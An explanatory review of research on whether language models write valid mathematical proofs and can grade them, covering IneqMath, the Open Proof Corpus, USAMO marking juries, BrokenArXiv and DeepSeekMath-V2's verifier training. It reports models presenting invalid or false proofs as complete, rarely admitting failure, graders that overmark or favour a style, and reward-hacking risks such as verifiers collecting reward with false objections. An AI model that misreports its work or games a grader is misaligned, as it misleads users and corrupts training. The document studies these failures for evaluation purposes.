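With more tokens, R1-0528 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 122 more right answers. The number of solutions that passed every judge rose by 75 for Gemini but only ten for R1-0528. A longer chain of thought can therefore lead to more valid proofs, but models with the same gain in right answers can differ widely in how many valid proofs they add.

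GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy on the leaderboard, well above that of any general model there. Grok 4 had the highest final-answer accuracy, 76 percent, but an overall accuracy of only 8 percent. Its solutions failed mostly because of logical gaps. It may have reasoned unsoundly or left too much of its reasoning out of the written solution, and a proof marker would object to either.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns, because scores for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 levelled off beyond about 20,000 tokens. The large gains in the table are compatible with this because they come from giving models enough room to finish. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from August 2025, so the leaderboard does not show how the gap has changed in the best models of 2026.

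### Theorems, examples and self-criticism

If a model fails because it does not know which theorem to use, supplying the theorem should help. Sheng and colleagues tried this on 200 training problems, using theorems from the reference solutions. Overall accuracy improved by up to 11 percentage points, with the largest gain for o3-mini. However, these problems came from textbooks, and the theorem often reveals the main idea of a solution.

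In a more realistic test, the researchers gave models the theorems that appeared most often in the training set, whether or not they suited the problem. On 40 test problems, providing one or two of these theorems lowered the overall accuracy of Grok 3 mini, o3-mini and o4-mini but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weaker models may have tried to use a theorem just because it was provided.

The IneqMath project page reports that worked examples usually changed overall accuracy by less than two points and tended to reduce final-answer accuracy. With three examples, o1's final-answer accuracy fell from 62.5 to 53 percent while its overall accuracy stayed at 8 percent.

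Asking a model to criticise and revise its own solution was more promising. One round raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 43 to 48 percent on 40 problems, a gain of about two solutions. In a published example, o4-mini had to find the least value of (a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² for positive a and b with a+b=1. Its first solution claimed that symmetry forces the minimum to occur at a=1/2. Its criticism pointed out that symmetry does not rule out other turning points. The revision then filled the gap. If g(x) = (x + 1/x)², then

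g″(x) = 2 + 6/x⁴ > 0,

so the sum g(a) + g(1−a) is convex and can have only one turning point, its minimum. The answer, 25/2, stayed the same, so an answer key would have given the two versions the same mark.

### Right answers marked by people

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used human markers on a much larger scale than the USAMO study. Thirteen former IMO contestants or finalists in national IMO selection marked 5,062 proofs by six reasoning models as correct or incorrect. The problems ranged from national contests to the IMO shortlist, and 43 percent of the proofs were correct.

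One part of the corpus tests whether right answers come with valid arguments, using 112 problems from four answer-only contests held in 2025, including the AIME and HMMT. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer, asking a model to try again if necessary, and had people judge whether the arguments were valid. They then combined the share of valid arguments with the model's usual final-answer accuracy to estimate how often it would produce both a right answer and a valid argument.

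Dekoninck and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost about 8 percent and o3 lost almost 30 percent. Only 59.5 percent of o3's answers contained a correct proof. The two figures for o3 are consistent if the 59.5 percent is a share of all its answers, including wrong ones. Its final-answer accuracy would then be just under 90 percent, and about two-thirds of its right answers would have valid proofs.

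This is much better than Mahdavi and colleagues found on the IMO shortlist, where at most one in seven right answers came with a fully correct solution. The models here were newer and the problems easier. Although every solution to the 112 problems had the right answer, invalid arguments were more common on the harder problems, and more common in geometry than in the other main subjects. Marking the same solution twice removes the mismatch between AIME and USAMO problems, but the size of the remaining gap depends on which problems the researchers choose.

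The corpus contains no proofs by general models, so it cannot settle whether reasoning models prove more than general ones. Its results show that reasoning models with similar final-answer accuracy can differ widely in how often they justify their answers.

### How much R1-0528 changed

R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, wrote valid proofs much more often than the original. Guo and colleagues tested both versions on the 200 proof problems in their study of error types, with the same judge. The table shows the percentage of proofs the judge accepted.

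| Level | Problems | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high school | 52 | 17.3% | 26.9% |
| Senior high school | 88 | 10.2% | 42.0% |
| Undergraduate | 60 | 16.7% | 38.3% |
| All | 200 | 14.0% | 37.0% |

The updated model produced 46 more correct proofs than the previous version, 28 of them on senior high school problems. It overtook o3 (32.5 percent) and scored far higher than o1 (14 percent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (14.5 percent). Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, with 59 and 59.5 percent.

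The hardest of these problems approach olympiad level, but most come from school or undergraduate mathematics, and R1 still failed more than four-fifths of the junior high school problems. Its low USAMO score was therefore probably not due only to the contest's difficulty. The researchers left out routine exercises, though, so even the school problems needed some careful thought.

On IneqMath, R1-0528 improved over R1 much more in right answers than in valid solutions. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, it gave 146 right answers, 47 more than R1 gave with a limit of 10,000, but only nine more of its solutions passed every judge. The higher limit accounts for some of the gain in answers. The share of solutions that passed the logical-gap judge rose from 17.5 percent for R1 to 52 percent for R1-0528, but the share that passed the approximation judge fell from 81 percent to 20 percent.

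Part of that fall may have come from the approximation judge counting exploratory calculations as steps in the argument, if the text it marked included them, although its instructions allowed approximations used only for intuition. QwQ-32B, another open model that prints its working, also passed this judge only about a fifth of the time. Even without this judge, R1-0528's overall accuracy could not have exceeded 49 percent, because the toy-case judge failed 51 percent of its solutions.

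Dekoninck and colleagues' human-marked corpus includes a version of R1 released while the marking was under way, presumably R1-0528. It still wrote correct proofs significantly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, although R1-0528 had earned slightly more points than either on the 2025 USAMO. The corpus is a better guide to the models' relative strength because it has far more problems.

### Could strict judges explain the gap?

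A serious concern about Guo and colleagues' results is that they may overstate the gap between right answers and valid proofs, because the judge sometimes rejected correct uses of unfamiliar theorems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also took the test and came first, and it may have given higher marks to proofs written in its own style. The exact percentages should therefore be treated with caution, but strictness does not easily explain why R1-0528 did so much better than R1 under the same judge.

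IneqMath's all-or-nothing standard is in some ways harsher than ordinary contest marking. A harmless arithmetic slip can fail a solution that would get 6 out of 7 on Evan Chen's scale. But calculation errors are relatively rare in these results, and most failures involve missing or unjustified reasoning. Even if only the logical-gap judge had checked R1's arguments, R1's overall accuracy could not have exceeded 17.5 percent.

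There is also evidence that the IneqMath marking is sometimes too lenient. Sheng and colleagues present a solution by o4-mini as an example of how a theorem can repair a proof. The problem is a version of the one GPT-4o attempted, and the solution has to show that a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 is at least 13/3. It correctly proves that a² + b² + c² ≥ 3 and that abc ≤ 1, then combines them to conclude

a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ 3 + 4/3 = 13/3.

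This does not follow, because the second fact gives an upper bound on abc and the proof needs a lower bound. The same argument would show that a² + b² + c² + 4abc ≥ 7, which is false for a triangle with sides 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, where the left side is about 5.5. The paper labels the solution correct, and its expert comment calls the derivation rigorous.

Another o4-mini solution that the paper labels correct depends on the claim that, for all positive u, v and w,

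(v+w)/√((u+v)(u+w)) < 2u/(2v+w) + 2u/(2w+v).

At u=0.1 and v=w=1, the left side is about 1.82 and the right side about 0.13. The two examples don't show how often judges miss such errors, but they make it hard to attribute the whole gap to harsh grading. If judges are more likely to miss errors in polished solutions, the scores may even overstate how well the stronger models prove.

Dekoninck and colleagues gave their human markers detailed guidance on which omissions to accept, partly as a more direct precaution against harsh marking. Two people marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. If their errors were independent, each marker was wrong about 5 percent of the time. Errors at that rate could explain much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8 percent loss, but not o3's loss of almost 30 percent. Some of o3's loss might reflect a terse style, since a proof can fail for leaving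 out a step that the model could have justified.

If models write their arguments precisely enough, a program can check them and avoid the problem of marking style altogether. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in elementary logic. Many of the tasks use a small proof language whose rules fit in a short prompt. The checker allows minor slips in notation and identifies the first substantive error.

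On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35 percent, DeepSeek-V3.1 49 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94 percent. On MATH-500, which checks only final answers, the same three models scored within four points of each other. Gemini's proof score is close to its MATH-500 score of 91 percent, while GPT-4.1's is more than 50 points below its MATH-500 score of 87.6 percent. These results are consistent with stronger models having a smaller gap between answers and proofs, although the two tests use different problems.

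High final-answer accuracy does not guarantee a high proof score, even when a program marks the proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a score of 99.5 percent for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, but o4-mini consistently finished in the bottom half on ProofGrid, well below R1. On a harder proof-writing task, it scored 6 percent and o3 scored 22 percent. The strongest models now do well on several of the basic tasks, but no model solves the hardest ones.

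## Can models recognise an invalid proof, including their own?

People marked the proofs behind much of the best evidence so far, but marking by hand is slow. Thirteen markers working with Dekoninck and colleagues took four weeks to judge 5,062 proofs. At that pace, they would need about 80 years to judge as many responses as R1-Zero wrote during training. Testing models on large numbers of proofs, or rewarding them for writing valid ones, requires a faster grader (a person or model that reads a proof and scores it). For proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, the grader is usually another language model.

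A grader's mistakes cause different problems in testing and in training. In a test, random mistakes make the scores noisier, but better models should still score higher on average. A consistent bias does more harm. *Beyond Benchmarks* points out that even a grader that is right about most proofs can rank models wrongly if it favours some models. In training, the main danger is reward hacking, because a model may learn which invalid arguments the grader accepts. Worry about reward hacking led DeepSeek to use an answer key for R1.

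### Models as markers of the 2025 USAMO

After people had marked the 2025 USAMO solutions, Petrov and colleagues tried using models to mark them too. They gave o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked script. The table shows the average total that each grader awarded, out of 42.

| Author of the proofs | People | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
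|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| R1 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
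| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while human markers gave them 0.9. It marked almost every other model just as leniently and gave QwQ even more points, so this does not look like favouritism. Its marks were also useless for ranking the models, placing QwQ first and R1-0528, which the human markers rated best, ninth out of eleven.

The marks from o4-mini were much closer to the human ones, but they favoured OpenAI's models. On average, o4-mini gave the four OpenAI models 8.5 points more than people did, and the other seven 2.8 points more. It scored o1-pro slightly above R1-0528, although people gave R1-0528 ten times as many points as o1-pro. Petrov and colleagues put the bias at 41.3 percent, but this figure is hard to interpret because their appendix defines it by how large a gap could arise by chance when the OpenAI labels are shuffled, not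 by the gap they observed.

The bias may have more to do with writing style than with who made the model. The human markers found the solutions from o3-mini and o1-pro clear and logically organised, and a grader could easily mistake a tidy argument for a sound one. Petrov and colleagues also suspect that presentation affected the marks o3-mini gave. It gave its lowest marks to Flash Thinking and Grok 3, which often offered several solutions at once or set them out chaotically, while QwQ may have done well because its attempts were often simple to follow.

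### Deciding whether a proof is valid

Newer models did much better at a simpler task. Dekoninck and colleagues asked models to judge whether 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus were correct, and compared their verdicts with those of the human markers, who had accepted 36 percent of the proofs. The table shows how often the models agreed with the markers, both for a single judgement and for the majority verdict from five judgements.

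| Grader | One judgement | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| R1 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

GPT-4.1, a general model, scored below the 64 percent that a program would have scored by rejecting every proof. The reasoning models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all scored above 80 percent.

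Two people who marked the same proof agreed 90.4 percent of the time, so GPT-5 matched a human marker's verdict about as often as a second human would. GPT-5 may be more accurate than its score suggests, because the markers were probably wrong about 5 percent of the time. If GPT-5's mistakes are independent of theirs, its majority verdict was right about 95 percent of the time. But GPT-5 may overlook the same subtle errors in proofs as people, in which case its accuracy is lower than that.

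The comparison has two other weaknesses. The human figure comes from double-marked proofs across the whole corpus, not from the 292 test proofs, though the researchers drew the test proofs evenly enough that this probably matters little. For most of the project, the markers could also read o4-mini's list of possible faults in each proof, but Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the markers agreed with o4-mini.

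They give several reasons why their results look so much better than those from the USAMO. Their graders were newer, their prompts were more carefully written, and they had many more problems. They also asked only for a verdict, while a USAMO grader has to decide how many points an incomplete argument deserves. Giving the graders a correct solution to the problem made no significant difference, which suggests that being unable to solve the problem wasn't the main reason the graders failed.

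A grader can also be useful even if its verdicts are unreliable. In another experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then chose one. Choosing a proof that it judged correct, or one that it gave its highest mark, raised the share of valid proofs from 26 to 36 percent. Comparing the proofs two at a time in a tournament raised it to 47 percent. o4-mini seems to find it easier to decide which of two proofs is better than to decide whether either is correct.

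### The jury for the 2026 USAMO

For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena's researchers used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a jury. Each model marked every solution out of seven and could run code to check calculations. When the three marks were close, the jury's mark was the lowest of them. When the marks were further apart, each model read all three assessments and marked again, and the jury's mark was the lowest of the new marks. The researchers chose the lowest because they had found that models tend to mark too generously.

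People then reviewed every solution. The table compares their final scores with the jury's and with those of each grader.

| Author of the proofs | People | Jury | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

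GPT-5.4 gave almost the same marks as the human graders. Gemini gave Opus's proofs 66.1 percent, while the human graders gave them 47.0 percent, a difference of eight points out of 42. Gemini inflated Opus's score more than its own, so self-preference doesn't explain its errors. Opus inflated its own score more than it inflated Gemini's, but proofs from three models on six problems are too few to establish a bias.

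All three graders agreed with people about GPT-5.4's proofs, but this is weak evidence that they grade well. Those proofs had few faults, so even a lenient grader would make few mistakes. The difference between good and lenient graders appeared only when many of the proofs were bad.

The close match between the jury and the human reviewers also overstates the jury's reliability, because the reviewers read the graders' explanations as they worked and relied on the jury to find the errors on the geometry problems. Still, they often overruled Gemini and Opus, while they almost never needed to correct GPT-5.4.

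This accuracy took a lot of preparation. Gemini wrote the first marking schemes from sample solutions, and some were so rigid that they penalised small variations on a valid method. The researchers had to rewrite most of them. They later concluded that they had still underestimated how much the schemes mattered, because slight wording problems often misled the graders.

### Errors planted in correct proofs

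In most studies of grading, people have to find the errors in a model's proof before anyone can tell whether a grader missed them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted the errors themselves. They took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, chose a target mark for each at random, and damaged the parts of the proof that earned the points they wanted to remove. Most of the errors were logical gaps or misapplied theorems, and only a few were slips in calculation. Two people independently marked the resulting 48 solutions.

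The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa. It is calculated by dividing the average squared difference between two sets of marks by the average expected if the same marks were paired at random, then subtracting the result from 1. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the differences are squared, one three-point disagreement counts as much as nine one-point disagreements.

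The two human markers had a kappa of 0.76. They gave exactly the same mark 58 percent of the time and were within a point of each other 85 percent of the time. None of the 20 models tested reached that kappa. The next table shows results for six of them, using the average of 16 marks for each solution. "Average error" is how far the model's marks were above or below the human ones, in points out of seven.

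| Grader | Kappa, with scheme and solution | Average error | Kappa, proof only | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

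With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could be due to chance. But most models were much further behind, and even the best kappa fell to 0.53 when the graders had no marking scheme or correct solution. Grading without these is closer to the situation of someone who asks a model a new question and wants to know whether its proof is valid.

Most models gave too many points when they had a marking scheme, and many gave too few without one. Ospanov and colleagues found that a scheme can lead small models to award most of the points for each line of the scheme because the proof contains something resembling what that line describes. A planted error is a good way to expose this habit, since the damaged proof keeps the structure and vocabulary of the correct one.

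Although reasoning models often write invalid proofs, long reasoning made them much better at marking proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa for a single attempt averaged 0.23 when it marked the solutions without a chain of thought and 0.63 when it reasoned first. DeepSeek-V3.2's kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

Another way to improve a weak grader, proposed by Ospanov and colleagues, is to have it write a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The grader then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, focusing mostly on marks whose justifications have rated well so far or that it has rarely checked. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for its best majority-vote result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already much better, stayed at 0.66. The method needs both a marking scheme and a correct solution, so it can't check a proof of something new.

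These results are less encouraging than those from the Open Proof Corpus and MathArena, but they don't contradict them. A grader can be good at separating valid proofs from invalid ones and still award 5 points where a person would award 2. Errors that arise naturally in proofs may also be more obvious than errors an expert has carefully introduced. Ospanov and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, the best grader in MathArena's jury. Their study shows that a grader that does well on ordinary model-written proofs may still miss subtle errors.

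### How many of the accepted proofs are valid?

How far anyone can trust the proofs a grader accepts depends on both the grader's accuracy and the share of the proofs it receives that are valid. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 proofs and correctly judges 90 percent of the valid ones and 90 percent of the invalid ones.

| | 10% of proofs valid | 60% of proofs valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 90 of 100 | 540 of 600 |
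| Invalid proofs accepted | 90 of 900 | 40 of 400 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are valid | 50% | 93% |
| Share of all proofs accepted | 18% | 58% |

The grader wrongly accepts a few of every hundred invalid proofs, but when only 10 percent of the proofs are valid, these mistakes make up half of the proofs it accepts. In Mahdavi and colleagues' study of the IMO shortlist, 3.8 percent of R1's solutions were fully correct. If this grader had marked them, only about 26 percent of those it accepted would have been valid.

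This matters most in training on hard problems, where few of a model's early proofs are valid. Even if a grader agrees with people nine times in ten, half or more of its rewards could go to invalid arguments. The training signal still has some value, since a valid proof is nine times as likely to earn the reward as an invalid one. But if the grader consistently accepts the same kind of invalid argument, the model can learn to produce it.

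The last row of the table shows the effect on testing. The grader scores the weaker model at 18 percent when it proves 10 percent of the problems, and the stronger model at 58 percent when it proves 60. This ranks the two models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 40. If the grader is also lenient towards one model's style, as o4-mini seemed to be, the ranking can change too.

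### Checking the same proof eight times

If a grader often misses errors, an obvious remedy is to ask it several times and reject the proof if any of the checks finds a flaw. Suppose each check has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw in an invalid proof. If the checks are independent, the chance that all eight miss it is

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06.

So a grader that misses most flaws on one reading would catch 94 percent of them in eight. The cost is that valid proofs also have to pass eight times. If each check wrongly objects to 5 percent of valid proofs, the chance that a valid proof survives is

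0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66,

and a third of the valid proofs are lost. This can still be a good bargain. If 10 percent of the proofs are valid to begin with, a single check leaves a set that is 13 percent valid, while eight checks leave one that is 56 percent valid. The lost proofs matter less in a search, where the model can write another proof, than in a test, where a false objection costs it points it deserved. A second look at each objection could save some of them, and DeepSeek later built such a step, called meta-verification, into its training.

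But real checks are not independent. The same model reads the same text each time, and some flaws are harder for it to see than others. Suppose half of the flaws are obvious, with a 55 percent chance of detection on each check, and half are subtle, with a 5 percent chance. The average is still 30 percent. After eight checks, almost all the obvious flaws are gone, but 66 percent of the subtle ones remain:

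(0.45⁸ + 0.95⁸) / 2 ≈ 0.33.

The grader now misses a third of all flaws rather than 6 percent. In the extreme case, it detects the same 30 percent of flaws every time, so running eight checks finds no more flaws than running one.

The Open Proof Corpus results show the same problem with majority votes. GPT-5 disagreed with the human verdict 10.7 percent of the time on a single judgement and 9.2 percent of the time when the majority of five judgements was used. If the disagreements had been independent from one judgement to the next, the majority would have disagreed only about 1 percent of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from mistakes by the human markers, which more GPT-5 votes can't correct. But if the markers are wrong about 5 percent of the time, their mistakes don't account for all of it.

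Ospanov and colleagues found a more extreme example, in which GPT-4o overmarked the planted-error solutions by an average of 3.06 points whether they used one mark, the average of 16 or the most common of the 16. They had set the models to vary little between attempts, which made the marks more alike. More variation would help with marking errors that occur only on some attempts, but not with a false step that the model accepts every time.

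Checks are more likely to differ if different models run them, or if each looks for a different kind of fault, as the IneqMath judges do. MathArena's jury uses this idea when it takes the lowest of three marks. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may still miss the same errors.

### Models as judges of their own work

A model may be at a disadvantage when checking its own proof, because the same mistake that led it to write a false step may well lead it to accept that step on rereading. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this by having four models judge their own and one another's proofs.

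| Grader | Accuracy on its own proofs | Accuracy on the other three models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.9% | 84.8–87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 80.6–91.6% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 83.1–86.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.4% | 79.1–81.9% |

Three of the four models were least accurate on their own proofs. Gemini judged 91.6 percent of o3's proofs correctly, so those proofs were not especially hard to judge. The samples were small, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The figures also don't separate invalid proofs that a model accepted from valid ones it rejected, so they don't directly measure how often a model missed its own mistakes.

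Models also rarely report that they have failed. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 in which the model stated that it couldn't solve the problem. All but five of these came from o3, and even o3 gave an invalid proof more often than it reported failure. A reader should therefore give almost no weight to whether one of these models presents its proof as complete.

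### Asking for proofs of false statements

BrokenArXiv, the MathArena test mentioned earlier, gives newer models false statements to prove. Its 87 statements are altered results from research papers published between February and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a result from each paper's summary into a plausible statement that contradicts the original, for example by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. A person then reviewed the statements. The prompt is an instruction to try to prove the statement, with no hint that it may be false.

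A response earns full credit if it points out that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. It earns half credit if it changes the statement without saying so, perhaps by adding an assumption, and proves the new version. It earns nothing if it claims to prove the statement as given, or if the new version still plainly contradicts the original result. Another model grades the responses. This is much easier than grading ordinary proofs, because any proof of a false statement must be invalid and the grader doesn't have to find the mistake.

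| Model | BrokenArXiv score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% |

Because of the half credit, these scores are not exactly the share of statements on which a model avoided a false claim. But Opus's score of 4.5 percent means it claimed a proof, or did something nearly as bad, almost every time.

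Each of those false proofs contains at least one wrong or unjustified step that the model presented as sound. This is direct evidence that the models lack rigour on research-level statements, and it doesn't depend on how strict a marker is. It is much weaker evidence about how often the same models write valid proofs of true statements. GPT-5.4 earned 95 percent on the 2026 USAMO, where every statement it had to prove was true and the mathematics was more elementary. A model could also get a perfect score on BrokenArXiv by always saying that it can't find a proof, so a high score is not evidence of mathematical ability.

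The instruction to prove the statement may explain part of the result, because a model that tends to go along with its user will assume a proof exists. The researchers tested this with the 56 statements from March, asking three models whether each original and altered statement was true or false. In a separate experiment, they kept the instruction to prove the statement but had the models criticise and revise their proofs up to twice.

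| Model | Score when asked for a proof | Score after self-criticism | True statements judged true | False statements judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.8% | 34.8% | 81.3% | 60.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% | 63.4% | 49.1% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% | 52.7% | 41.1% |

Gemini called 60.7 percent of the false statements false when the question allowed for that answer, but scored only 13.8 percent when asked for a proof. Some of its correct verdicts must have been guesses, since it also got nearly a fifth of the true statements wrong. Even so, it seems to have written proofs of many statements that it would have rejected if asked whether they were true. The other two models, GLM 5.1 and Step 3.5 Flash, could hardly tell the true statements from the false ones. They were right 56.3 and 46.7 percent of the time overall.

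Self-criticism helped Gemini and Step 3.5 Flash but made almost no difference to GLM 5.1. The researchers read the responses and found that the models mostly tried to repair their proofs without considering that the statement might be false. Finding a gap is useful when a better argument can fill it, but a proof of a false statement can't be repaired.

A model that can find errors on request will not necessarily look for them before it claims to have a proof. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate grader in MathArena's jury, where it looked for faults in someone else's proof of a true statement. But it scored less than 40 percent when it had to write the proof itself and the statement was false. Some of the difference is because the research statements are harder than olympiad problems.

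## How can training reward the proof itself?

A reward for proofs has to depend on the argument, so a person or a model must read each proof during training. Researchers first trained models to score solutions one step at a time. In November 2025, DeepSeek's researchers described a different method for DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a trained verifier reads the whole proof. Other groups adapted the method in 2026, and one of their systems reached the gold-medal threshold at that year's IMO under official marking.

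### Scoring one step at a time

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model. One learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, and the other learned to predict whether each step was correct. To train the second kind, people labelled individual steps as positive if they were correct and made progress, neutral if they were correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

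Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have missed at least one error in each. They stopped at the first step they marked negative. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The researchers scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps was correct, so one doubtful step gives it a low score. For example, if nineteen steps each have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.1, the score is about 0.08.

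They then had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. The step-scoring model chose a solution with the right answer on 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choices had the right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the model that learned from final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. It also did better in a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions.

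The reward model only chose among solutions written by another model. The researchers deliberately did not train that other model with reinforcement learning, leaving this for later work, so the experiment did not produce a model that could write proofs. They also counted a choice as correct if its final answer was right, so they measured final-answer accuracy even though the labels concerned the reasoning.

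Omissions are also hard to label step by step. For the first inequality in the opening section, a solution that tries only a=b=c contains a correct substitution and a correct calculation. The first error is the claim that the result is the minimum for all a, b and c, and a labeller has to look back over the whole argument to see which cases are missing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining a reward for each step among the method's drawbacks.

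A step-scoring model is also learned and makes errors of its own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using one brings back the opacity and the risk of gaming that an answer key had removed. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) avoids a learned scorer by taking step rewards from the proof checker Lean, but this works only for proofs written in Lean.

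### How DeepSeek trained its verifier

For DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them on a scale with three values:

- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof
- **0.5** for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
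- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap

Under the scoring rules, a proof that relies on a result from a paper must also prove that result. An invented reference, like those Gemini 2.5 Pro produced on the 2025 USAMO, should therefore earn no credit.

The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes an analysis of the proof's faults and ends with a score, s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward is

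R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns 0.5, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

This reward depends on the score and ignores the analysis, so a verifier can earn it with a false criticism, much as a model can give a right answer without a valid proof. Suppose the verifier reads the solution that tries only a=b=c, which deserves 0. It could object that t² + (1−t)² isn't smallest at t=1/2, give the proof 0 and collect the full reward. But that calculation is right, and the real fault is the missing cases.

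A false objection matters because the model that writes the proofs will later use the verifier's analyses to revise them. It could try to fix a correct calculation and leave the real gap open.

### Checking the verifier's objections

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, a check on whether the faults a verifier reports are real and justify its score. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. They then added its rating to the verifier's reward:

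R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis that the meta-verifier rates 0 earns nothing even if its score is exactly right.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both quality figures and part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from analyses that it rates more highly but that are no better. The trained verifier learned to check both proofs and objections to them.

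### A reward for accurate self-assessment

The next stage trained a generator, the model that writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

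R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, also written s, and s′ is now the score that the generator gives its own proof. R_meta is the score for the generator's analysis of its proof. If the response has the right format and the analysis is otherwise sound, R_format and R_meta are both 1, and the total reward is as follows.

| Verifier's score | Generator marks itself 0 | Generator marks itself 0.5 | Generator marks itself 1 |
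|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

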